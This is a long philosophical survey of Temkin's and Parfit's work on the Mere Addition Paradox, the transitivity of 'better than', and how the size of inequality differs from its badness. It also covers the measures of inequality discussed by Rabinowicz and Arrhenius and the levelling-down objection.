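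A failure of transitivity for "not worse than" is much less troubling than one for "better than". Parfit imagines a novelist and two poets competing for a prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, but comparisons between poets and novelists are too rough for either poet to be better or worse than the novelist. The first poet is then not worse than the novelist, and the novelist is not worse than the second poet, but the first poet is worse than the second. Parfit can similarly accept that B is not worse than A without having to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, because C may be worse than A even if C is not worse than B and B is not worse than A. Temkin's conclusion is more radical because it applies to "better than".

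### The premise about equality

The simplest solution is to say that the inequality in A+ makes it worse than A. The outcomes would then rank A, B, A+ from best to worst, and the paradox would disappear. The argument against transitivity works only if this solution fails.

Parfit agrees that the inequality in A+ is a bad feature, but denies that every way of avoiding it would be an improvement. He compares it to suffering. If extra people have good lives that include some pain, the world contains more suffering than it would without them. It would be better if they suffered less, but not if they had never existed. Likewise, it would be better if the extra people in A+ were as well off as everyone else, but he thinks nobody can plausibly say that they should never have lived just because, unknown to them, others are even better off.

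Comparing A+ with B is different because the same four people exist in both outcomes, and the two at 4 in A+ could have been at 8 instead. Here egalitarians do count the gap against A+. B's higher total would make it better even if equality didn't matter. But if everyone in B is at 7, both outcomes total 28, and the case for B rests on equality and any special concern for the worst-off.

Temkin isolates the premise that the gap between 10 and 4 counts against A+ when the alternative is B, where the people at 4 would be better off, but not when the alternative is A, where they would not exist.

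Parfit's original explanation was that the badness of inequality depends on how it comes about. But A+ has the same history whichever outcome we compare it with, so its history cannot explain why its inequality counts in one comparison and not in the other. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* (2005) separates the idea that origins matter from the idea that alternatives matter, and argues that only the second threatens transitivity. Parfit had already withdrawn the claim about origins in a note to *Acts and Outcomes* (1996).

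An egalitarian could do without the premise that the gap counts in one comparison and not in the other. She could count it in both and say that A+ is worse than A regarding inequality, but not worse overall, because the value of the extra lives makes up for it. But then the extra lives in B have value too, and if each outcome has a fixed value, B must be better than A. Only someone who wants to keep all three judgments needs the premise.

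### Essentially comparative or internal?

In the 1997 essay, which Dancy quotes, Temkin calls an ideal essentially comparative if the factors relevant to comparing two outcomes "may vary depending on the alternatives being compared". If equality is such an ideal, there is no fact about how good A+ is regarding equality "considered just by itself". He contrasts this with the internal aspects view, which he then called the intrinsic aspect view. On that view, how good an outcome is regarding an ideal depends "solely on features internal to the situation".

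Only the internal aspects view guarantees that A+ is equally good or bad regarding equality, whatever we compare it with. The welfare levels in A+ are (10, 10, 4, 4) in every comparison. If we measure inequality by the sum of the gaps, A+ scores 24 while A and B score zero, so A+ is worse than both regarding equality by the same amount. If every other ideal also gives each outcome a fixed score, and the scores combine into one overall value, the overall ranking is transitive, like any ranking by a single number.

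On the essentially comparative view, how good A+ is can depend on whether we compare it with B or with A. We therefore can't infer from "A is better than B" and "B is better than A+" that A is better than A+, because a factor that counted against A+ in the comparison with B may be irrelevant in the comparison with A. The view allows transitivity to fail but doesn't require it to, since a factor's relevance could vary between comparisons without ever changing a ranking.

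Something similar happens within the ideal of equality alone. A and B are both perfectly equal, yet on the premise about mere addition, B is better than A+ regarding equality and A is not. Temkin accepts that essentially comparative ideals violate the principle that equivalent things compare alike with everything else.

Dancy points out that the principle would surely hold if it concerned how much equality each outcome contains, because A+ contains less than A and less than B. But how much A+'s inequality detracts from its value varies. So the essentially comparative view, at least on this reading, is about the badness of inequality and leaves its size fixed.

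### Other ideals with the same structure

Temkin considered the obvious remedy of applying the internal aspects view to every ideal. We would then count the inequality in A+ against it in both comparisons, which would remove one of the arguments behind the paradox. But he argued that this would distort several other ideals that people care about.

One principle is that the best outcome is the one whose worst-off members are best off. Suppose that a population has several groups at different levels, and that everyone dies of old age except the best-off group, whose lives then get slightly worse. If the principle is applied only to each outcome's internal features, it ranks the later outcome higher, because the worst-off people in it are far better off. Temkin finds this absurd, because the principle expresses a special concern for the worst-off, and their deaths do nothing to satisfy that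 concern.

His example about utility is closer to the paradox. Many people think we can make an outcome better in terms of utility only by benefiting people already in it, not by adding more people. On this view, A is better than B, because the two people in A would lose 2 units each in B and the new people's welfare cannot make up for that. B is better than A+, because two of the four people in A+ would lose 2 units each in B and the other two would gain 4 each. But A is not better than A+, because nobody in A would gain or lose anything by moving to A+. Utility alone therefore produces the same conflict with transitivity, so rejecting the premise about equality would not answer Temkin's whole case.

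He also doesn't think we can escape the problem by restricting such principles to cases where exactly the same people exist. Dancy illustrates the problem with scores. On the principles that apply to every comparison, three alternatives score 9, 6 and 2. A restricted principle that applies only between the first and the third gives them −2 and 10. The first beats the second by 9 to 6, and the second beats the third by 6 to 2, but adding the restricted scores makes the third beat the first by 12 to 7. Dancy makes the ranking transitive again by giving the second alternative a restricted score of zero and counting all the scores in every comparison.

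### How far Temkin endorsed the conclusion

The radical conclusion of the 1987 argument follows only if we accept Parfit's assumptions. Temkin later admitted that he hadn't made his own distance from the arguments clear enough, for rhetorical reasons he came to regret. Still, for many years he did claim that "better than" is not transitive, which by 2014 he thought had been "too strong". He now describes his arguments as impossibility results, which show that we must give up some very plausible belief but leave open whether it should be transitivity.

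His confidence in the stronger claim also rested on a different kind of argument. The philosopher Stuart Rachels, whose interest in the subject began with the 1987 article, devised it, and Temkin published his own version in 1996. It starts with two years of torture and moves through pains that are each slightly milder than the last but several times as long. At every step the longer pain seems worse. But the sequence ends with a pain no worse than one extra mosquito bite a month over a very long life, which almost everyone would prefer to the torture. Because the argument needs only one person's welfare, it could succeed even if the argument from equality fails.

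Temkin's later work also gives equality a smaller role. He leaves it out when he lists ideals whose most plausible versions are essentially comparative, naming utility, the principle about the worst-off, the Pareto principle (that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody) and a view about how outcomes affect particular people.

Parfit never accepted the radical conclusion. In *Acts and Outcomes*, he allowed that the ranking of two choices can depend on what else we could do. Suppose you can save a stranger's arm by making a great sacrifice, or do nothing. Saving the arm is the better choice. But if you could save both arms with the same sacrifice, it would be wrong to save only one, while doing nothing might still be permissible. Saving one arm would then be a worse choice than doing nothing. Parfit thought this did not threaten transitivity, because "better than"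 and "a better choice, given these alternatives" are different relations, and each is transitive. The example also gives little support to the essentially comparative view of outcomes, since the stranger is still better off with one arm saved than with none.

### The exchange with Norcross

In 1999 the philosopher Alastair Norcross challenged the person-affecting reasoning behind Temkin's argument. According to the person-affecting principle, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for people. This gives a natural reason to think that A+ is not worse than A, because nobody is worse off in A+ than they would otherwise have been. Norcross granted that the principle is plausible but argued that it fails in the cases where Temkin needs it. He thought the dispute should matter to consequentialists in particular. If "better than" is not transitive, some choices may have no best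 option, which could allow a consequentialist to accept genuine moral dilemmas.

Temkin replied in the same year that Norcross's objections left most of his claims intact. He did not need the principle to hold in every case, and there are strong reasons to think it does not. Parfit had pointed out that a policy of depleting resources could change who is born later. It might greatly lower the quality of life in the distant future but be worse for no particular person, because the people living then would never have existed under another policy. Temkin had his own reason for doubt, since in *Inequality* he attacks a close relative of the principle, which he calls the Slogan, for ruling out the idea that levelling down could make an outcome better in any respect. He came to hold that the person-affecting principle is false but that person-affecting reasoning is sometimes persuasive.

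Temkin later proposed the Narrow Person-Affecting View to try to capture the persuasive part. On this view, we should want people who will exist whatever we do to be as well off as possible. For people whose existence depends on our choice, we should only avoid harming them, and we harm them only if they could have been better off in another available outcome. This gives all three of Parfit's judgments. B is worse than A, because the original two drop from 10 to 8. A+ is not worse than A, because the original two lose nothing and the extra two have no better alternative. When the choice is between A+ and B, B is better, because all four people exist either way and the 4 units that each extra person would gain outweigh the 2 that each original person would lose. Temkin concedes that the view is implausible in cases like resource depletion, and Ross (2015), in *Rethinking the person-affecting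 principle*, finds serious problems in each of his formulations.

The premise about mere addition is also in tension with Temkin's own account of inequality. He accepts that (4, 4, 4, 4) is better than A+ regarding equality, although nobody in it is better off. So the gap in A+ can count against it even when the people at 4 would gain nothing from the alternative. The premise requires that the gap not count when A+ is compared with A, because those people would not exist in A. But on Temkin's account a complaint depends on a person's position within a single outcome, and the two people at 4 in A+ are below the other two whatever the alternative is.

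Temkin could answer, as he does about the worst-off, that we object to the gap for the sake of those who fare worse, and that it would do them no good never to have existed. This answer makes sense if inequality is bad for those people, but it is harder to defend if, as he believes, the badness of inequality is impersonal.

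## How much inequality and how bad, 1993 to 2003

On the premise about mere addition, the size of the gap in A+ is fixed, but how bad the gap is depends on which alternative A+ is compared with. Temkin also separates the size of an inequality from its badness for reasons unrelated to transitivity. In the 2001 summary of his book, he writes that egalitarians care about how bad an inequality is, and not simply how much inequality there is.

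There are more roaches than whales and more numbers than mountains, but nobody minds these inequalities. Temkin thinks that some inequalities between people don't matter morally either, and his plainest cases involve desert. Parents may freely make sacrifices so that their children will live better than they did. A criminal in prison may be worse off than other citizens because he freely chose crime when he could have been as well off as they are. Temkin considers neither inequality unfair. He contrasts these people with those unlucky enough to be born poor, severely disabled, or with the "wrong" skin color in a racist society.

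Suppose the worse-off person in (9, 1) freely chose the life that put her at 1, while the worse-off person in (6, 4) had bad luck. The gap is 8 in (9, 1) and 2 in (6, 4), so (9, 1) has four times as much inequality. But on Temkin's view only the inequality in (6, 4) is bad.

Two people can therefore agree about how much inequality capitalism produces and that only undeserved inequality is bad, but still disagree about how bad capitalism's inequality is. They may disagree about how often poor people are poor through no fault of their own. Temkin wonders how many of the arguments between egalitarians and their opponents are really about this.

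These cases make the distinction hard to deny, but they rely on how people reached their welfare levels, which a list such as (9, 1) leaves out. It is harder to say whether two gaps of the same size can differ in badness when everyone is equally deserving and only the welfare levels differ.

### High levels and low levels

McKerlie observes that Temkin gives a definite and simple answer to one question about equality, which is whether the badness of a gap depends on how well off the people are. Temkin thinks a gap of a given size is worse between people at low levels of welfare than between people at high levels.

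Some people believe the opposite, on the ground that equality is a luxury for prosperous societies. In extreme scarcity, unequal shares may keep some people alive when equal shares would leave everyone to die. Temkin replies that this shows only that the unequal outcome is better all things considered. The inequality in it is still very bad, because it determines who lives and who dies. An egalitarian who also cares about other things can call the inequality very bad and still think that removing it would do too much harm.

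Others believe that the level makes no difference. If you are 1,000 units below someone, you need 1,000 more units to catch up, whether you are at 1,000 or at 1,000,000. Temkin agrees that "in a sense" both cases contain the same amount of inequality, but denies that this settles how bad it is. A person at 1,000 is half as well off as someone at 2,000, and has 33 percent of their combined total. A person at 1,000,000 is 99.9 percent as well off as someone at 1,001,000, and has 49.98 percent of their combined total. Temkin concludes that the person at 1,000 fares much worse relative to the better-off person, and that this makes the inequality at the lower level worse.

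He then criticizes the economists' "mean-independent" measures, such as the Gini coefficient, which give the same score when everyone's level rises in the same proportion. On such a measure, the inequality in (1, 10) is exactly as bad as the inequality in (100, 1,000), so a shortfall of 9 at level 1 counts as much as a shortfall of 900 at level 100. Temkin points out that these measures therefore give more weight to gaps at low levels, although economists assumed they were neutral about whether inequality matters more at high or low levels. He thinks the extra weight is justified but much too large. Being 9 units worse off matters more at level 1 than at level 100, he writes, but not "100 times more!"

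The figure of 100 assumes that, at any given level, a gap a hundred times as large is a hundred times as bad, which need not hold for mean-independent measures. It doesn't hold for the Gini coefficient, because a larger gap also raises the mean. The coefficient is about 0.41 for (1, 10) and 0.022 for (100, 109), which makes the gap at the lower level 19 times as bad. Other mean-independent measures give other factors, and a defender could look for one with a modest factor. But on every such measure, multiplying everyone's welfare by 100 makes the inequality no worse, so (1, 10) and (100, 1,000) are equally bad, although the gap grows from 9 to 900. Anyone who thinks the absolute size of a gap matters will object to that.

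McKerlie objects to the ratios themselves, asking why they should matter more than the absolute gap. If one person is at 5 and another at 10, the gap is as large as everything the worse-off person has. If they are at 100 and 105, the gap is still 5, but it is only 5 percent of what she has. McKerlie compares two basketball players, one of whom makes two three-point shots in a season while the other makes one. The striking fact is that the first made one more shot, not that he made twice as many. McKerlie allows that inequality may be different, but says Temkin doesn't explain why.

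The comparison suits welfare because, by Parfit's convention, each unit of welfare is an equal benefit, just as each shot is worth three points however many a player has already made. When every unit has the same value, it is natural to count how many separate two people.

Temkin's argument also seems to shift between two meanings of "relative". Egalitarians care how people fare relative to others, in that they compare people, but it doesn't follow that they care about relative differences in the sense of proportions. Saying that one person is 1,000 units below another compares them just as much as saying that she is half as well off.

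Temkin could appeal to examples of sharing. A child who gets one piece of candy when her sister gets two will protest, but she might not if they got ten and eleven. However, the eleventh piece gives a child less pleasure than the second, so this reason for caring more about inequality between small shares disappears once we measure shares in units of equal benefit.

Inequality at low levels may seem worse for another reason. We may care more about a person at 1,000 simply because she is badly off, whether or not anyone else is at 2,000. Prioritarianism holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, and that comparisons between people have no importance of their own. Temkin thinks that many people mistake this view for egalitarianism. His own verdict about high and low levels may rest on the same mistake, since the poorer person in a poor pair is always worse off than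 the poorer person in a rich pair.

### Rabinowicz's distinction

Temkin uses the distinction between size and badness to correct particular errors. In *The size of inequality and its badness*, Rabinowicz generalizes the distinction and gives an account of size that starts from pairs of people. The size of the inequality between two people is the distance between their welfare levels, measured in absolute or relative terms. It doesn't depend on how well off anyone else is. The size of the inequality in a whole outcome can mean either the degree of pairwise inequality or its amount. The badness of the inequality between two people may differ from its size in several ways.

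Temkin describes the gap between 1,000 and 2,000 and the gap between 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 as equal in size but different in badness. They are equal in size if we measure distance in absolute terms. If we use ratios, the first gap is larger, and it may be worse only because it is larger. So this example, unlike the cases of desert, doesn't establish the distinction between size and badness on its own. But someone who measures size by ratios will still need the distinction for (1, 10) and (100, 1,000). The ratio is 10 in both, and Temkin's criticism of the economists implies that the inequality in (100, 1,000) is worse, so his judgments about badness match neither absolute nor relative distance.

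The distinction also allows for a narrower version of Temkin's claim that inequality is complex, in which the size of inequality is fairly simple and only its badness is complex. In the Sequence for ten people, the gaps add up to 81 both when one person is worse off and when nine are. People can agree about this and still disagree about which outcome is worse.

The size of inequality still isn't completely simple, since we have to choose between absolute and relative distance and between amount and degree. But if two people disagree because one means a difference and the other a ratio, they can resolve it by saying which they mean. They could define all their terms and still disagree about whether it is worse for one person to be below nine others or for nine people to be below one.

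In *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, Arrhenius (2013) calls the relation "at least as unequal as", which concerns the size of inequality, only "primarily" descriptive. He credits the reason to the philosopher Sven Danielsson, whose point appears in a footnote of Rabinowicz's. To say that Nir has higher welfare than Ole is to say that Nir is better off, which is already an evaluation. The point is correct, but it does little to undermine the distinction between the size of inequality and its badness, because the evaluation concerns what is good for Nir and for Ole, and even someone who doesn't mind inequality at all has to make it.

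A harder problem is which parts of people's lives to compare. Temkin imagines that God has two equally deserving servants, Job1 and Job2. For forty years Job1 enjoys every blessing while Job2 is wretched, and for the next forty they trade places. There is no inequality between them if we compare their whole lives, but there is a vast inequality throughout if we compare them year by year. Temkin thinks God could still be criticized for this arrangement, and he likewise objects to a caste system in which everyone takes a turn in every caste. But he thinks each way of comparing people, including by their whole lives, is plausible in some cases.

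We can say how much inequality there is between the two Jobs without a moral view. Each comparison gives a definite amount, which is zero for their whole lives and large for any given year. We need a moral view only to decide which of these inequalities matters, much as we need considerations of desert to decide whether the gap in (9, 1) matters.

### Does the gap between two people depend on anyone else?

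Rabinowicz claims that the size of the inequality between two people does not depend on anyone else. This can seem to conflict with complaints in Temkin's sense, which often change when other people are added. The table compares pairwise inequalities with complaints in three small outcomes.

| Outcome | Gap between a person at 10 and a person at 1 | Complaint of a person at 1 against the average | Complaint of a person at 1 against all those better off |
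|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| (10, 1, 1) | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| (10, 10, 1) | 9 | 6 | 18 |

In (10, 10, 1), the person at 1 is 9 units below each of two people. Her complaint against all those better off is the sum of these two gaps, so it doubles from 9 to 18, though the first gap is still 9. This account of complaints therefore fits Rabinowicz's claim.

The complaint against the average can also be built from fixed gaps, though it seems more troublesome because it takes three different values while the gap stays at 9. A person's shortfall from the average is the sum of her distances from everyone, including herself, divided by the number of people, with distances to people below her counted as negative. For the person at 1, this is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 in (10, 1), (9 + 0 + 0)/3 = 3 in (10, 1, 1), and (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6 in (10, 10, 1). The complaint changes because adding a person adds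 another distance to the average, while the distance between the original two people stays the same.

The negative distances show that it would be odd to treat this complaint as the size of an inequality. In (10, 5), the person at 5 is 2.5 below the average. If we add someone at 1, the average falls to about 5.3, and the person at 5 is only about 0.3 below it, but she is still 5 below the person at 10. She may have less to complain about now that someone is worse off than she is, but that is a claim about how bad the inequality is, not how large it is.

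McKerlie, who credits the point to Risa Kawchuk, notes that adding people at the lowest level, as in the change from (10, 1) to (10, 1, 1), reduces inequality if we look only at the largest complaint against the average. If we keep adding people until one person is at 10 and ninety-nine are at 1, each poor person's complaint falls to 0.09. If this figure measured how far apart a rich and a poor person are, it would mean that the gap between them had almost closed, although neither person's level had changed. The figure is at least intelligible as a measure of what a poor person can object to, since she now fares as well as nearly everyone.

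Adding a person at 1,000 to (10, 1) makes the gap between the other two less striking, and perhaps changes how much it matters, but it doesn't change the size of the gap. Someone might still feel that it does, because the person at 10 and the person at 1 seem far apart in (10, 1) but not in (1,000, 10, 1). But the difference in height between two hills may also seem trivial next to a mountain, and nobody thinks that the mountain has made it smaller.

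It may not be obvious what relative distance is relative to. In Temkin's example, two people have 1,000 and 2,000, so the worse-off person has a third of the total. With more people, a person's share of the total also depends on what the others have. A person at 1 has 9.1 percent of the total in (10, 1), 8.3 percent in (10, 1, 1) and 4.8 percent in (10, 10, 1). If the size of the inequality between two people is to be independent of everyone else, a relative measure must use only those two people's levels. We can use the ratio between them, for example, or the gap as a share of the higher level, which is 0.9 between a person at 10 and a person at 1 in all three outcomes.

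This doesn't rule out the Gini coefficient, because we can measure every gap in absolute terms, average the gaps, and only then divide by the mean. The division is then a step in measuring the inequality of the whole outcome. But we can't say that the gap between two people is itself smaller because the mean is higher.

None of these cases gives us a reason to say that size depends on other people, and they don't prove that the badness of a single gap does either. If we add up complaints against everyone better off, each gap of 9 adds exactly 9 to the total, whoever else exists. The badness of a gap would depend on others only if it mattered, for example, that the person at the bottom is already below someone else.

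### Amount and degree

To measure the inequality of a whole outcome, we have to combine the distances between many pairs of people. Rabinowicz distinguishes the amount of this pairwise inequality from its degree, roughly as we distinguish how much salt is in water from how salty the water is. If we pour two identical glasses of salt water into a jug, the jug contains twice as much salt as either glass did, but the water is no saltier.

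Arrhenius reports that Rabinowicz measures the amount of inequality by adding up the differences in welfare between all distinct pairs of people. Rabinowicz also proposes another measure, which is this sum divided by the number of pairs. For the welfare levels (10, 20, 20), the differences are 10, 10 and 0, so the sum is 20 and the average is about 6.7.

With a fixed population, the sum and the average rank outcomes in the same order, because the number of pairs is constant. In the Sequence, for example, both rise until the middle and then fall.

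They differ when the number of people changes. If we double (10, 1) to get (10, 10, 1, 1), the sum quadruples from 9 to 36, because each person at 1 is now below two people at 10, which makes four gaps of 9 instead of one. The comparison with salt fails here, since the amount of salt in the jug only doubles. Two of the four gaps are between people from different copies of the original pair. Those gaps would still be 9 units wide if the copies lived on opposite sides of an ocean and knew nothing of each other, though someone might think that they wouldn't matter then.

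The effect of the doubling on the average depends on whether we pair each person with himself, as it does with the two versions of the Gini coefficient. If we count all n² ordered pairs, the average is 4.5 before and after the doubling. If we count only distinct pairs, it falls from 9 to 6. With k copies of the original pair, this second average is 9k/(2k − 1), which approaches 4.5 as k grows.

Both averages are reasonable readings of "degree". If degree should be like saltiness, so that copying a population doesn't change it, we need the average over all ordered pairs. The average over distinct pairs, which Arrhenius finds in Rabinowicz, is the one we need if degree should measure how far apart two different people typically are. On that reading, copying a population makes it less unequal.

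The choice between absolute and relative distance is separate from the choice between amount and degree. Subramanian (2016), in *Inequality, Poverty, Two Invariance Conditions, and a Product Rule*, discusses an axiom for each choice. Under scale invariance, inequality stays the same when everyone's income is multiplied by the same number, and under replication invariance, it stays the same when the population is copied. Subramanian notes that people widely regard both axioms as innocuous, although some economists have challenged them, and that together they commit us to an essentially relative approach to income and population size.

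The table applies both tests to (10, 1) by comparing it with an outcome that has twice as many people and with one where everyone's welfare is twice as high. The relative gap is the difference between the two welfare levels divided by the higher one.

| Measure | (10, 1) | (10, 10, 1, 1) | (20, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences | 9 | 36 | 18 |
| Average difference, distinct pairs | 9 | 6 | 18 |
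| Average difference, all ordered pairs | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Sum of relative gaps | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Average relative gap, distinct pairs | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average relative gap, all ordered pairs | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Only the measure in the last row satisfies both axioms. Someone who insists on both has therefore made two substantial choices about what "size" means, even if she thinks of them as technical conditions.

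The choice among these measures depends on what we want to know. Arrhenius mentions research on whether inequality affects social cohesion, self-respect or economic growth. The sum would usually be useless for such research, because India would have far more inequality than Iceland simply by having so many more people. The sum is harder to dismiss for a moral judgment, because Temkin holds that numbers count for inequality as they do for other bad things. We can accept this and still agree that copying a population doesn't make it more unequal in degree. We also need not adopt the sum of the gaps. Doubling (10, 1) doubles the number of worse-off people, so numbers would still count if the badness only doubled too.

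Arrhenius uses both the sum and the average as measures of how bad inequality is. He notes that Rabinowicz offers the sum only as a measure of how much inequality there is. A formula can be used to measure either size or badness, so we can't tell from the formula alone which one a writer means.

### How the badness of a gap can differ from its size

On the simplest view, the badness of a welfare gap equals its size, so a gap twice as large is always twice as bad. Rabinowicz mentions that badness may instead depend on the distance between "priority-transformed" welfare levels, or that larger distances may receive extra weight. A measure of badness can do both.

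A priority transformation replaces each welfare level with a number that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases. Prioritarians use such functions to give more weight to benefits for the worse off. Taking square roots, for example, turns the levels 16 and 25 into 4 and 5, which differ by 1, and the levels 400 and 409 into 20 and about 20.22, which differ by about 0.22. Both original gaps are 9 units, but with this function the gap at the lower level is more than four times as bad.

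The function comes from prioritarianism, but measuring distances between transformed levels gives a view different from prioritarianism. Suppose we lower the better-off person in (25, 16) to 16. For a prioritarian who adds up the square roots, the total falls from 9 to 8, so the change is for the worse. The distance between the roots falls from 1 to 0, so the change is an improvement with regard to inequality. A person who accepts this measure still cares about comparisons between people, and uses the transformation only to decide how much each comparison counts.

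Square roots also fit what Temkin says about high and low levels, as the next table shows.

| Pair | Difference | Ratio | Difference between square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 9 | 10 | 2.16 |
| (100, 109) | 9 | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| (100, 1,000) | 900 | 10 | 21.6 |

By this measure, a gap of 9 is about five times as bad between welfare levels of 1 and 10 as between 100 and 109. The inequality in (100, 1,000) is ten times as bad as that in (1, 10), so raising everyone's welfare in the same proportion makes inequality worse. Neither the difference between welfare levels nor their ratio gives both results.

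If we use logarithms instead of square roots, the distance between transformed levels depends only on the ratio of the original levels, so log 10 − log 1 equals log 1,000 − log 100. That distance is then both a relative measure of the inequality's size and a priority-transformed measure of its badness. An egalitarian who thinks that (1, 10) and (100, 1,000) are equally bad could say that they are equally unequal. She could also say that the inequality in (100, 1,000) is a hundred times as large, but that we should discount it because everyone is better off.

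A transformation can give more weight to gaps at low levels without using ratios, which gives Temkin a partial answer to McKerlie. Suppose that the weight of each unit of welfare halves with every step up the scale. The gap between 3 and 4 is then a quarter as bad as the gap between 1 and 2. If we move the zero point down by ten units, the same gaps lie between 13 and 14 and between 11 and 12, and the higher gap is still a quarter as bad as the lower one. With square roots, however, the higher gap is about 65 percent as bad as the lower one before the move and 92 percent afterward. So Temkin could hold that inequality is worse at low levels without assuming that welfare has a real zero. He would still need to give McKerlie a reason for weighting low-level gaps more heavily, and concern for the badly off is a reason that prioritarians can share.

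Giving larger gaps extra weight reflects a different thought, that one large gap may be worse than several small ones with the same total. In (10, 10, 1) the gaps are 0, 9 and 9, and in (10, 5, 1) they are 5, 4 and 9. Both sets add up to 18, because with three people the middle person's distances from the other two always add up to the gap between top and bottom. The two outcomes therefore have the same amount and the same degree of inequality. But if we again use squaring to give larger gaps extra weight, the totals are 162 for (10, 10, 1) and 122 for (10, 5, 1), so the inequality in (10, 10, 1) is worse.

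The two departures can have opposite effects. The levels 1 and 4 are 3 units apart, and the levels 100 and 121 are 21 units apart. Their square roots differ by exactly 1 in both cases, so the two inequalities are equally bad on the priority-transformed measure. If we instead square the gaps between the original levels, we get 9 and 441, so the inequality between 100 and 121 is 49 times as bad. An egalitarian who finds both ideas compelling has to decide how to balance them, and she can't work that out from the size of the gaps.

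Some of Temkin's measures give extra weight to larger complaints, which is different from giving extra weight to larger gaps. In (10, 10, 1), the person at 1 is 9 below each of the other two. Squaring each gap and then adding gives 81 + 81 = 162. Adding the gaps first, to find her complaint against all those better off, and then squaring gives 18² = 324. On the second method, the first gap alone would contribute 81, and the second adds 243, so how bad it is for her to be below one person depends on whether she is already below another.

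In the Sequence, each of ten people is at level 10 or level 1, so every unequal pair has the same two levels. If the badness of a gap depends only on those levels, every unequal pair is equally bad. There are 9 such pairs when one person is worse off, 25 when five are and 9 when nine are. If we add up the badness of the pairs, the Sequence must therefore get worse and then better, with its first and last outcomes tied. Squaring the gaps, for example, gives 729, 2,025 and 729, whereas squaring the complaints made the first outcome far worse than the last. As long as we add up pairs, neither a priority transformation nor extra weight for larger gaps can produce Temkin's other two orderings, "better and better" and "worse and worse". Those orderings require a different way of combining the pairs, such as first combining each person's gaps into her own complaint.

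## Bad for someone or simply bad: the 2003 exchange

Combining a person's gaps into one complaint makes sense if inequality is bad for her. Someone who is below nine people then has nine disadvantages, and we can ask how bad it is for one person to have them all. But Temkin denies that inequality has to be bad for anyone. He defends this in his reply to the levelling-down objection, which he thinks may be the most powerful argument against egalitarianism.

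### Levelling down

Levelling down makes the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone, as in the change from (2, 1) to (1, 1). In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin also describes a harsher case, in which the move toward equality harms everybody. If (10, 5) becomes (3, 2), both people lose, but the gap between them shrinks from 5 to 1. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems committed to calling this change an improvement in one respect.

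Pluralists can reply that the loss of welfare outweighs the gain in equality. Gustafsson points out that this limits how much equality can matter. If we measure the badness of inequality by the sum of the gaps, levelling (2, 1) down to (1, 1) removes one unit of inequality and one unit of welfare. For the change to be bad overall, a unit of inequality must count for less than a unit of welfare. Gustafsson makes this limit much stricter by adding people at the lower level.

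Critics of egalitarianism usually argue for the stronger conclusion that equality is valuable only for its effects. They infer this from the claim that levelling down is not better in any respect.

### The Slogan

Temkin thinks the objection is persuasive mainly because of a general principle he calls the Slogan: one outcome cannot be worse (or better) than another if it is worse (or better) for no one. If the Slogan applied only to overall judgments, equality could still count in favor of (1, 1), as long as something else outweighed it. Critics therefore need a stronger version, on which an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect.

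Temkin finds the same thought behind many other arguments. Economists often consider it irrational to pass up a change that would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Robert Nozick, defending free exchange, imagines people who each choose to give the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain twenty-five cents. Everyone else still has what they had before, so Nozick asks what they could complain about. According to Temkin, people who rely on the Slogan rarely state or defend it, and instead just ask how an outcome could be worse if it is worse for nobody.

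One of Temkin's counterexamples to the Slogan is resource depletion, which can make the future worse without being worse for any particular person. But this example doesn't help much with equality, because a defender of the Slogan can restrict it to outcomes that contain the same people, as (2, 1) and (1, 1) do. So Temkin needs a counterexample in which the same people exist in both outcomes.

### Saints and sinners

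Temkin imagines two afterlives for the same saints and sinners. In the first, say, the saints are at 8 and the sinners at 2, which is what each group deserves. In the second, the saints are still at 8 but the sinners are at 9. The second is better for the sinners and worse for nobody, so the Slogan implies that it is not worse in any respect. Temkin expects most people to disagree, because they think people should fare well in proportion to how well they have lived, and they see something bad in mass murderers faring better than saints.

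McKerlie finds the example persuasive but ironic, because Temkin is defending equality with a principle that isn't egalitarian. The counterexample still works, since one exception refutes a universal principle. But a critic could make an exception for desert and go on applying the Slogan to equality. Temkin replies that the critic would then have to explain, without citing the Slogan, why equality isn't another exception.

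The philosopher John Broome defends a principle similar to the Slogan: an outcome is better if it is at least as good for everyone and definitely better for someone. He agrees that the second afterlife may be worse, but only because it is worse for the saints, who suffer an injustice. Temkin answers that the saints might live in a separate heaven and know nothing about the sinners, or might be happy for them, since they are saints. He doubts that the injustice would then make the saints' lives any worse.

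Temkin also argues that Broome's principle fails even if injustice does harm the saints. Suppose the saints would rise from 8 in the first afterlife to 10 in the second, but the injustice lowers their welfare by 1 unit, so they end up at 9 while the sinners are at 10. Even counting this harm, everyone is better off than in the first afterlife, so Broome's principle ranks the second higher. Temkin thinks it is not better, because sinners should not fare better than saints.

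In another variation there are only sinners, and they fare even better than saints deserve to. Temkin considers this unjust, although it is not bad for the sinners. Broome sees no injustice, because he thinks desert determines only how people should fare relative to each other. Temkin replies that desert also concerns how well people fare in absolute terms. Otherwise, he argues, we would have no reason of justice to care whether everyone's life was wonderful or wretched, as long as decent people were proportionately better off than thugs.

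The world of sinners is Temkin's clearest example of something that is bad but not bad for anyone, but it is a poor model for inequality. Every unequal pair includes a worse-off person, and the inequality could be bad for that person. Inequality is more like the afterlife that contains both saints and sinners, where the saints might be victims and the question is whether the injustice harms them.

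### The objection without the Slogan

Refuting the Slogan may not be enough to defeat the levelling-down objection. Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, reports Parfit's view that the objection is more plausible than the Slogan and does not depend on it. We could accept that some things are bad without being bad for anyone, and still find it implausible that inequality is one of them.

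Temkin says that he doesn't understand people who give up the Slogan but still find the objection crushing. He thinks they are only pointing out an implication of egalitarianism that some people dislike, and that an "insistent denial" of that implication is not an argument. But Parfit is entitled to be surer of his judgment about a case than of any principle that would explain it. Temkin relies on his judgment about the saints and sinners in the same way. This does leave Parfit with nothing further to offer someone who judges the case differently.

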